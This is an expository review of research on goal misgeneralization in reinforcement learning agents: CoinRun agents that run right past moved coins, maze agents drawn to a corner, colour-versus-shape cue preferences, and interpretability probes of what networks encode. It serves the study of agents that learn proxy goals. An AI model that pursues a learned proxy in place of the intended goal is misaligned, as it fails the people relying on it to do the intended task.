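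The test doesn't show whether IMPALA resists memorization in particular or is simply hard to train on such images. It also doesn't show which part of the observation the network would use if both were visible. Song and colleagues also mention an earlier test, by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in which agents with more parameters memorized mazes and grid worlds better.

### Why norms did not predict the gap

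If small norms explained good generalization, a network's norms should predict its generalization gap. For classifiers, theorists have derived upper bounds on this gap that multiply the norms of the layers. The product can be much larger than the norm of the whole network. Four layers with a norm of 2 each give a product of 16, even if the policy they form together has a norm of 1.

When Song and colleagues added layers in linear control, these bounds rose quickly while the actual generalization gap shrank. Two measures that work for deep classifiers also failed to track the gap. When the researchers varied width instead, only one of the norm products tracked it.

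An agent's margin is the score of the action it takes minus the highest score of any other action. The normalized margin divides this by a norm-based measure of how sharply the network's outputs can change. Classifiers with larger normalized margins usually generalize better. In the CoinRun experiments, however, the average normalized margin fell as the networks grew, even though the larger networks generalized better. A preference for small norms may still contribute to the benefit of size, but the available measures don't show how.

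### Larger agents in Procgen

In Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues had already found that larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. They used up to 4 times as many channels in each IMPALA layer, or about 16 times as many parameters. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) reduced the average gap to optimal performance from 0.58 to 0.36. Besides enlarging the network, they gave it several frames at once and changed its type of convolution, so the improvement wasn't due to size alone.

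More recent work suggests that the location of the parameters matters as much as their number. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) point out that about 84% of the IMPALA network's 626,256 parameters are in one layer, which has a separate weight for each feature at each position in the image. They averaged each feature over the whole image before this layer, which discards most information about position and makes the layer much smaller. The largest version of their network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on new levels, with 35% fewer parameters. In the easy games, the two designs performed similarly on training levels and differed more on new ones.

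Averaging makes it harder for a network to rely on an object's position on the screen, though convolutional networks can still infer position from the edges of the image. Averaging is a more specific explanation than network size. It resembles the earlier example of stars and moons, where the architecture determined whether a network could use location as a shortcut.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) also varied the image size, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, without changing how much of the level was visible. With each design at its best settings, the averaging network scored 28% higher than IMPALA. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, and saliency maps became more concentrated on objects relevant to the task.

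Higher resolution may make a true cause more available if it was previously too small to recognize. But in CoinRun, it enlarges the coin and the wall by the same factor, so their relative size in pixels stays the same.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) recommends reporting, along with the generalization gap, how the agent chooses actions from its policy and what a random policy scores on both sets of levels. Suppose a trained agent's gap is 3 points, and a random policy scores 3 on the training levels and 2 on the new ones. One point of the agent's gap may then reflect easier training levels rather than anything the agent learned.

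All these studies measure return on new levels from the same generator, which can't reveal whether an agent runs for the wall.

### What "simplicity bias" means in SimBa

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, report that an architecture with a stronger simplicity bias lets agents benefit from more parameters. Their measure describes untrained networks. They give a network random weights, calculate its output at 90,000 points on a two-dimensional grid, and split the resulting pattern into frequencies. The complexity of the network's function $f$ is the average frequency, weighted by the size $\tilde f(k)$ of each component:

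$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

A function with nine tenths of its weight at frequency 1 and one tenth at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. Swapping the weights raises it to 9.1. The simplicity score is the average of $1/c(f)$ over 100 sets of random network weights.

The SimBa architecture normalizes its inputs, adds residual connections and keeps the size of its internal features steady. When Lee and colleagues increased the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three simulated humanoid tasks, returns rose with SimBa and fell with a standard fully connected network. Across several architectures, those with higher simplicity scores also gained more from extra parameters.

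These experiments examined return and scaling and did not test whether agents rely on cues. In the main tasks, agents received measurements of their bodies instead of images, and no experiment paired a cue with the true cause of reward and then separated them. A preference for low-frequency functions could help an agent learn smooth control, but it could also favour a shortcut if the cue is simpler than the true cause.

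SimBa's input normalization could reduce reliance on a cue that varies more widely than the cause, if the two arrive as separate inputs. Suppose the cue varies twice as widely. Normalization would make them vary equally, and the cue's share in the smallest-norm example with a single level would fall from 80% to 50%. But if the inputs are individual pixels, a wall would still cover more of them than a coin after normalization.

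### When larger classifiers rely more on a cue

Research on classifiers gives reason to doubt that larger networks rely less on cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* found that deeper networks relied more on an easily available cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect of size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* when they gave rare examples extra weight in training.

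The study grouped examples by label and cue, then recorded the test error of the worst group. Training gave every group the same total weight, regardless of size.

| Dataset | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of models large enough to fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | About 55% |

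Average error fell as the models grew, so the usual measure of performance would have hidden the problem.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to memorization. A small model can't memorize the rare examples, so giving them extra weight in training pushes it toward the true cause. A large model can memorize each one while still relying on the cue. Memorizing an example increases the norm of the model's parameters, so a bias toward small norms favours whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorize.

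The synthetic training set contains 3,000 examples, and the cue agrees with the label in 90% of them. Each example has 100 very noisy numbers that indicate the cause and 100 much clearer ones that indicate the cue. Even the average of the cause's numbers gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on the cause would have to memorize roughly 480 examples. A model that relies on the cue would have to memorize only the 300 in which the cue is misleading. If the cue agreed with the label only half the time, that number would rise to 1,500. In that condition, large models did better than small ones on the worst group.

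Giving rare examples more weight eventually makes no difference to a large linear classifier, because training approaches the max-margin solution, which depends only on which examples are present. Removing common examples does help. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA data, chosen to make the groups equal in size, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

If the same holds for agents, adding new levels that separate the cue from the true cause of reward should be safer than repeating a few such levels, but Sagawa and colleagues did not test agents.

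### Evidence that size does no harm

The harmful effect of size depends on how the classifier trains. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size when training gave no extra weight to rare examples. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this ordinary kind of training more widely, with several image and language networks, and found that larger networks never did noticeably worse on the worst group.

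Whether larger networks did better depended on pretraining. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and on a language dataset, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference among networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks may already extract the true cause well, which would make it more available, but the experiment didn't measure this.

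*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical analysis of regression, also finds that under ordinary training, making a model larger generally improves or stabilizes its performance on rare groups.

### When implicit regularization favours the cue

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that implicit regularization can itself create reliance on a cue. The paper starts with a linear regression in which the label depends only on the cause, and the cue correlates imperfectly with the cause. With enough data and no penalty on the weights, the model learns to ignore the cue.

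Adding a penalty proportional to the squared weights to the loss changes this. The table gives each feature's typical contribution (its weight times its standard deviation) under this penalty, assuming that the cue varies three times as widely as the cause, their correlation is 0.9, and data are unlimited.

| Penalty coefficient | Contribution of the cause | Contribution of the cue |
|---|---|---|
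| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The cue needs only a third of the weight to produce the same output, so a stronger penalty shifts the model toward it.

Bombari and Mondelli then analyse a nonlinear model with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer. When this model has far more parameters than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if its own training includes none. The coefficient of this effective penalty is

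$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

where $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how nonlinear the activation function is. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a tanh activation gave a coefficient of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the cue. A nearly linear activation gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

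The formula again does not include the number of parameters, so once the model is wide enough for the result to apply, making it wider has no effect. Doubling the number of examples halves the effective penalty. The theorem covers networks in which only the last layer is trained, but Bombari and Mondelli also observed reliance on the cue in a fully trained two-layer network with little or no penalty.

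### Whether cues that vary by level explain the difference

In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the cues changed from level to level, while the classifiers had cues that kept the same meaning throughout the data. The smallest-norm calculation suggests that this difference could matter because a preference for small weights favours a feature shared by many training examples, where one weight serves them all. That feature is the true cause when every level has its own cue. But a cue that keeps its meaning across most examples, as backgrounds do in Waterbirds, has the same advantage, and memorizing a few exceptions may require smaller weights than relying on a noisy or weak cause.

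This probably explains part of the disagreement. It fits the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that increasing network size was harmful only when the cue was right for a large majority of examples and clearer than the cause. It also implies that implicit regularization does not favor the coin over the wall in ordinary CoinRun levels, since every level contains both.

The calculation doesn't explain why adding linear layers narrowed the gap in linear control, or why deeper classifiers rely more on a constant cue. Pham and colleagues also studied constant cues, but increasing network size did no harm in their experiments. Small networks may already have relied so heavily on the cue under ordinary training that larger ones had little room to do worse.

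None of these experiments varied both the network's size and the constancy of the cue in the same agent. One could do this by adding to the CoinRun screen a strip whose pattern encodes the distance to the coin. The code would be the same in every level in one condition, and would differ between levels in the other. After training networks of several sizes, the experimenters would scramble the strip in the training levels and measure how much reward each network lost. If constancy explains the disagreement, larger networks should lose less reward than smaller ones when the code differed between levels, but not when it was the same in all of them.

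## Whether the true cause goes unlearned or is learned and ignored

When an agent runs past a coin, the true cause of its reward, there are three possibilities. The network may not encode the coin, meaning that its activations (the values its units produce for a given image) carry no information about it. The network may encode the coin but not use that information. Or it may use the information in one output but not in another, for example in the critic's estimate but not in the actor's choice of action.

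### What probes, attribution maps and edited inputs can establish

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on the activations of one layer of a finished network, keeping the network's weights fixed. Given activations $h$, the probe computes $w^\top h + b$ and might predict "coin visible" when the result is positive. If the probe does well on new images, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

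A probe's good score doesn't show that the network learned the information in training, because even random filters preserve a lot of what is in an image. The usual control is to probe an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this control for Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the board from its activations but not from those of a randomly initialized copy. In CoinRun, probing for the coin also requires levels where the coin has been moved, because in ordinary levels a probe could score well by detecting the wall instead.

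A good probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads truth and falsehood from a language model's activations. They broke the activations into thousands of simpler features, then compared the 100 features that best matched the probe with the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 were on both lists. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%.

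Attribution maps, such as saliency maps, can suggest which objects matter to an output but not what role they play. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Pong, where the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball. When the experimenters hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. The maps had not revealed this dependence, because they marked the ball and both paddles as important, as they might for an agent playing sensibly.

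Editing the input, as in that test, gives direct evidence that an output depends on an object. Even if the output stays the same, the network may still encode the object in an earlier layer. To test whether an encoded feature affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Where CoinRun agents go when the coin moves

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent generally ran past it, though it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

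Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a different baseline and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A scripted policy that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but they suggest that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind the agent.

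The invisible coin is the better control for whether the agent responds to coins, because it shows how often a skilled agent would collect the coin by accident. The scripted policy lacks the trained agent's skill at surviving, so a gap between their scores could reflect that skill as well as any response to coins. Neither comparison shows which part of the network responds to the coin.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. In tests, this agent also collected coins in parts of the level where it had never seen one, so the failure isn't due to a general inability to learn about coins.

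### Why "move right" fits better than "go to the wall"

In ordinary levels, moving right and heading for the end wall lead to the same place. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. If the agent had a 3% chance of stopping each time, the chance of seeing no stops in 114 cases would be about 3%.

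The test is limited because training episodes end when the agent touches the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stop at a wall and had probably never seen the end wall from the other side. Still, its behaviour matches "move right" rather than "stay near the wall".

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the permeable-wall test, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. The actor kept moving right through the wall even though the critic's estimate fell as it did so.

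Attribution maps for the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Langosco and colleagues note that the coin might still affect the critic's value estimate somewhat. Averaging over many images could also hide opposite effects, for instance if a coin beside the wall raised the estimate and a coin elsewhere lowered it.

The wall is an example of a feature that one output uses and another doesn't. The critic's estimate depends on the wall or the end of the level, so the network that the actor and critic share must carry some information about one or the other. The actor could use this information too, but it doesn't treat the wall as a destination.

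### Why the two outputs learn different cues

Moving right is a good choice at most points in an ordinary level, so the actor can usually choose well without information about the distance to the end. The critic needs that information because it predicts return, which depends on the distance. With a coin worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that is certain to reach the coin has an expected return of about 9.9 from 10 steps away and 8.2 from 200 steps away. The difference is larger if the agent might die on the way. A wall that marks the end of the level is therefore more useful to the critic than to the actor.

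*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument with an imaginary factory inspector. The inspector only has to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but has to know how many parts remain to predict future reward. A representation that keeps only what one of these tasks requires can be useless for the other.

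They tested this by giving the actor and critic separate image-processing networks in Procgen and measuring the information in each. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. The actor's activations before and after a step carried 23% more information about the action taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. These measurements are too broad to show whether either network encoded the coin.

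When the actor and critic share a network, the actor may have more influence over what it encodes. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained PPO and DQN on the same maze with nearly identical networks. PPO represented two positions similarly if they called for the same action. DQN, which learns the value of each action, represented positions similarly if they were equivalent in the maze's structure, such as mirror images at the same distance from the goal. Another value-learning method that used only current data behaved like DQN, so DQN's store of old experience didn't cause the difference.

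If PPO does the same in CoinRun, the later layers would represent two images similarly when moving right is the best action in both, even if only one contains a coin. The network could then gradually lose information about the coin between the pixels and the action. This is an inference, since the maze had no misleading cue.

### Two accounts of the coin inside the network

Two studies of CoinRun agents seem to disagree about whether the network encodes the coin. Hilton and colleagues found a feature in the middle of their network that responded strongly to coins, along with others for buzzsaws, enemies and walls. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

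| | Hilton and colleagues | Trinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Original CoinRun, with the character's speed drawn in a corner | Procgen version |
| Network | Five convolutional layers, no residual connections | PPO agent, architecture not given |
| Layer examined | Third convolutional layer | Penultimate layer, and the action probabilities |
| Position of the coin | At the end of the level | Anywhere in the level |
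| Method | Images that activate each feature most, and attribution to the critic's estimate | Whether methods for requesting help react to the coin |

Hilton and colleagues also found that features were easier to interpret in agents trained on more levels. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse levels produce interpretable features highly unproven. The levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the end. Training on more levels could therefore help a network learn to recognize objects without training the actor to follow the coin.

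Their evidence that the agent uses a feature is strongest for buzzsaws. After they edited the network to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. The share was higher still, 32.20%, when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. They reported no such edit for the coin. The coin feature contributed to the critic's estimate, but attribution can't easily divide credit between objects that always appear together. As they point out, a critic that adds 1% for a coin and 1% for a long wall gives the same total as one that adds 3% for the coin and subtracts 1% for the wall.

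Trinh and colleagues wanted an agent to ask an expert for help when it met something unfamiliar, such as a coin in the middle of a level. They first let it ask when it was unsure which action to take. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the coin. They then trained an anomaly detector on the activations of the agent's penultimate layer in ordinary levels, and used it to trigger requests for help. These requests did not correlate with a coin in the middle.

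This is weak evidence that the coin was missing from the activations. A detector given the raw images performed only slightly better than the method based on uncertainty about actions, even though the images contained the coin. A coin covers few pixels, so a general anomaly detector can easily miss it.

In their other test, Trinh and colleagues trained a second policy to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. When this policy received the images as input, it handed control to the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never when the coin was absent. When it received only the agent's penultimate layer, it did so in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It seemed to hand over control near ledges, where coins often lay, and they inferred that it had no information about the coin itself.

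But asking near ledges worked well. Both policies far outperformed the other methods, so the second policy had little to gain from extracting a faint coin signal. That policy may have learned its own shortcut. The result suggests that information about the coin was hard to extract from that layer, but doesn't show that the information was absent.

The two findings are compatible, because a network could detect the coin in its third layer and lose most of that information before the last. Visible coins had a small effect on Langosco and colleagues' agent, which suggests that some coin information can reach the actor. Fitting a linear probe at every layer, testing it on moved coins, and comparing the results with those from an untrained network would give a clearer answer than either study.

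Armstrong and colleagues used a method that compared images from rewarded moments in training with unrewarded images from new levels, and produced two guesses at what the reward depended on. A person chose the guess that it depended on the coin, and 100,000 steps of training on that guess raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. Ordinary training had taken 200 million steps. This is a further hint that the network already encoded the coin, which would make such quick learning easier, but the experiment didn't examine the network's activations.

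### A maze agent that encodes the cheese

The best evidence that an agent can encode the true cause of reward comes from one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese always lay within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Distances in the maze partly predicted its choice, and it was more likely to go for cheese close to the fork.

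About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly correspond to positions in the maze) responded to the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the cheese's location.

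They could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, unless that part was far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also encode its location.

This maze agent encodes and uses the true cause of reward, the cheese, but its preference for the corner sometimes outweighs the cheese's influence. Encoding the cheese was useful in training because the cheese could be in any of up to 25 places. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always by the wall, so the maze result doesn't show that a CoinRun agent encodes the coin equally well.

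Most other recent probing studies of agents address different questions. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decodes the internal states of foraging agents to study memory and planning. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) found that networks trained to predict the next images in Breakout and Pong encode the state of the game almost linearly, and that editing this encoding changes their predictions. Such a network has to encode every object that affects the picture, whereas a policy network needs only the information that helps it choose actions.

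*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a map of a grid world from the agent's activations, then checks whether actions that are wrong in the real grid would be right on the decoded map. The same method could be useful for CoinRun. If an agent runs past the coin while its decoded map shows the coin in the right place, it has encoded the coin's position without using it.

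### Retraining only the last layer

Under the strong form of the gradient starvation theory, learning about the cause stops before the network has built a feature for it, so the feature should be missing. Under a weaker form, the output merely gives the cause too little weight, so earlier layers could still represent it, as in the simulations of the XOR model, where some units learned the cause while others followed the cue.

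In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that classifiers often do learn the cause. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. This can work only if the earlier layers already carry information about the cause.

Their first evidence came from Waterbirds. A network trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird correctly classified only 38.4% of the worst group of test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had evidently kept the information about the birds, but the backgrounds had overridden it. However, the network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have been able to recognize birds before it saw this cue.

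In one test, a network with no earlier training was trained to label pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The harder image determined the label. When the digit always matched the label during training, the network relied entirely on the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Yet when the harder image was also a digit, a linear classifier could identify it from the network's last convolutional layer with about 99% accuracy.

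As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a network on the easy digits alone, without the harder image in the bottom half. They tried to decode the harder image from this network's features.

| Harder image | Accuracy from a network that never trained on it | Did training on both halves with a perfect cue improve on this? |
|---|---|---|
| Another digit | 92.5% | Yes, to about 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | No, about the same |
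| Car or truck | 61.4% | No, about the same |

Filters learned for one kind of image often work for another, so much of the information about the cause could be decoded without any training on it. When the cue was perfect, as in ordinary CoinRun, training on both halves improved decoding in only one of the three cases. The other two showed no improvement, as strong starvation predicts. When the cue was right in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, decoding beat the control in all three cases, so even a few counterexamples led the network to learn about the cause.

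In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve a classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separate the harm a cue does to a network's features from the harm it does to the final classifier, much as Hüyük and colleagues divide regret. They retrain the classifier on images where the cue doesn't predict the label, then compare its errors with those of a network trained only on such images. The extra errors measure how much useful information about the cause the features have lost, which they call forgetting.

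They applied this to successive blocks of layers in four kinds of image classifier. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers mostly by losing information about the cause. A CoinRun network would fit the same pattern if its third layer detected the coin but its penultimate layer kept little information about it. Retraining only the last layer would then recover little.

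## Colour or shape: predicting which of two perfect cues an agent follows

The coin and the wall in CoinRun differ in size, colour and position, so it is hard to tell which difference makes an agent follow one rather than the other. A cleaner test uses a goal that the agent can recognize equally well by colour or by shape. The two cues always appear together during training, so they are equally predictive, and placing the goal randomly in each level keeps the agent from succeeding by heading for a fixed location. The experimenter then gives the trained agent two new objects, one with the old colour and one with the old shape, and records which it reaches first.

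The training reward favours neither choice, so the result depends on the network and its training history.

### A yellow line, then a yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the agent clearly favoured the object that matched the original goal's colour.

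However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the images gave the gem an advantage. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves only two or three pixels per cell in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the two vanish independently, an agent that goes for whichever one it can see, and chooses at random when it sees both or neither, would reach the gem first in about 65% of trials. The observed 89% is well above that, but it overstates the agent's preference for the gem.

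### The same agent can seem to prefer colour or shape

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences by using 5-by-5 mazes and redrawing the objects in pure colours. Training an agent then took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents differing only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent played 1,000 test levels. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to a visible one, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

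Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But many chose the line when it was green. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line was yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the agents detect the goal through one colour channel. A colour image has three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. The table lists what appears in the red and green channels when the background is black. The blue channel is empty for all four objects.

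| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

Suppose an agent has learned to find a yellow line using only the green channel. If it must choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it can detect only the gem, so it seems to prefer colour. If the line is green instead, the agent detects both objects, and the line looks exactly as the goal did in training. If it then chooses the line, it seems to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red channel would show the opposite preferences.

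This account predicts that agents that prefer a green line to a red one will also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

Under the channel account, red and green lines gave different results at first partly because of the background. The original mazes have textured backgrounds whose colours are unevenly distributed among the channels, so some objects stand out more in one channel than in another. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar.

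Another result doesn't fit. About half of the agents trained to reach a red line on a black background chose a red gem over a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected them to choose the yellow line, because the goal appeared only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same as a red one and a red gem doesn't, and could not explain the result. The yellow line's unfamiliar green component may have led some agents to avoid it. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, possibly because they responded to them as walls.

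### When the random seed decides

On black backgrounds, the red and green channels are about equally good for finding a yellow line. Roughly as many agents favoured red lines as green ones, and many had no strong preference. The training procedure was the same each time, so the random seed determined which channel an agent relied on.

Seeds matter less when one cue is much easier to learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on figures whose features pointed to different labels. Three kinds of network almost always classified these figures by colour, with little variation over ten seeds. Scimeca and colleagues explain that far more settings of a network's parameters classify by a simple cue than by a complex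 one, so training is likely to reach a setting that uses the simple cue from almost any starting point.

Even when agents from most seeds behave alike, a few may differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

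If a behaviour appears in 1 of 500 training runs, five runs have only a 1% chance of including it, and about 1,500 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. But 1 in 500 is not a measured rate for any particular behaviour. The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and a search that wide will usually find some agents that are unique in some way.

### Agents that usually preferred shape

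Brown and Young ran a larger version of the test and found that shape usually outweighed colour. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goals were 12 objects that combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 trained on one goal and then another. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned nothing, in at least some mazes, bringing the total to 298.

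The tests added a fourth colour and two more shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Brown and Young then summarized its choices by giving each object a score $s$, so that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This formula would fail if the agent's choices were inconsistent. If $A$ beats $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 73% of the time, each score difference is 1. The difference between $A$ and $C$ is then 2, so $A$ should beat $C$ about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's usual choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties.

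The preference for shape varied with the particular shapes and colours. Crosses had the strongest influence on later choices, and black had the weakest of any trained feature, probably because the walls were black too. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. Because the overall preference for shape is an average across such cases, an experiment with one line and one gem could easily find a preference for colour.

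### Why the experiments disagree

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of convolutional networks, and cite earlier work on image classifiers. But the agents that preferred the yellow gem also used convolutional networks, and the earlier work gives more weight to training data.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose labels mostly name kinds of objects. The classifiers matched new objects by shape more often than by colour. In one set of photographs, 15 networks with different seeds chose the shape match 63% of the time on average, up from 45% early in training. The rate varied between networks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, although their accuracy was almost identical.

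In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained small convolutional networks on artificial objects to prefer either shape or colour, depending on which one determined the labels. The preference for colour took fewer examples to develop. Before training, the networks chose the colour match 42% of the time, the shape match 38% and the texture match 20%. These initial preferences depended on how the images encoded texture. Untrained networks preferred shape when texture was part of the colour image, so Feinman and Lake put it in a separate fourth channel.

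*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) offers the closest comparison in reinforcement learning. The agent had a convolutional network and earned reward for walking up to the object that a word named. In training, an invented word, such as "dax", always referred to a black pencil. In the test, the agent was given the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It tended to choose the fork, which matched in colour, if it had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words. It tended to choose the pencil, which matched in shape, only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because the agent receives it directly in the pixels but has to learn to extract shape.

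Convolution alone therefore doesn't determine which cue an agent prefers. Architecture may still contribute, because Langosco and colleagues used a network with residual connections (IMPALA) and Brown and Young used a simpler one (NatureCNN). Nobody has compared the two networks on the same objects.

A more specific explanation is the size at which objects were rendered. In the original line-and-gem experiment, an object often covered only one to four pixels, which left little shape to recognize, whereas Brown and Young gave every cell 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in the simplified mazes, where cells were about 13 pixels wide.

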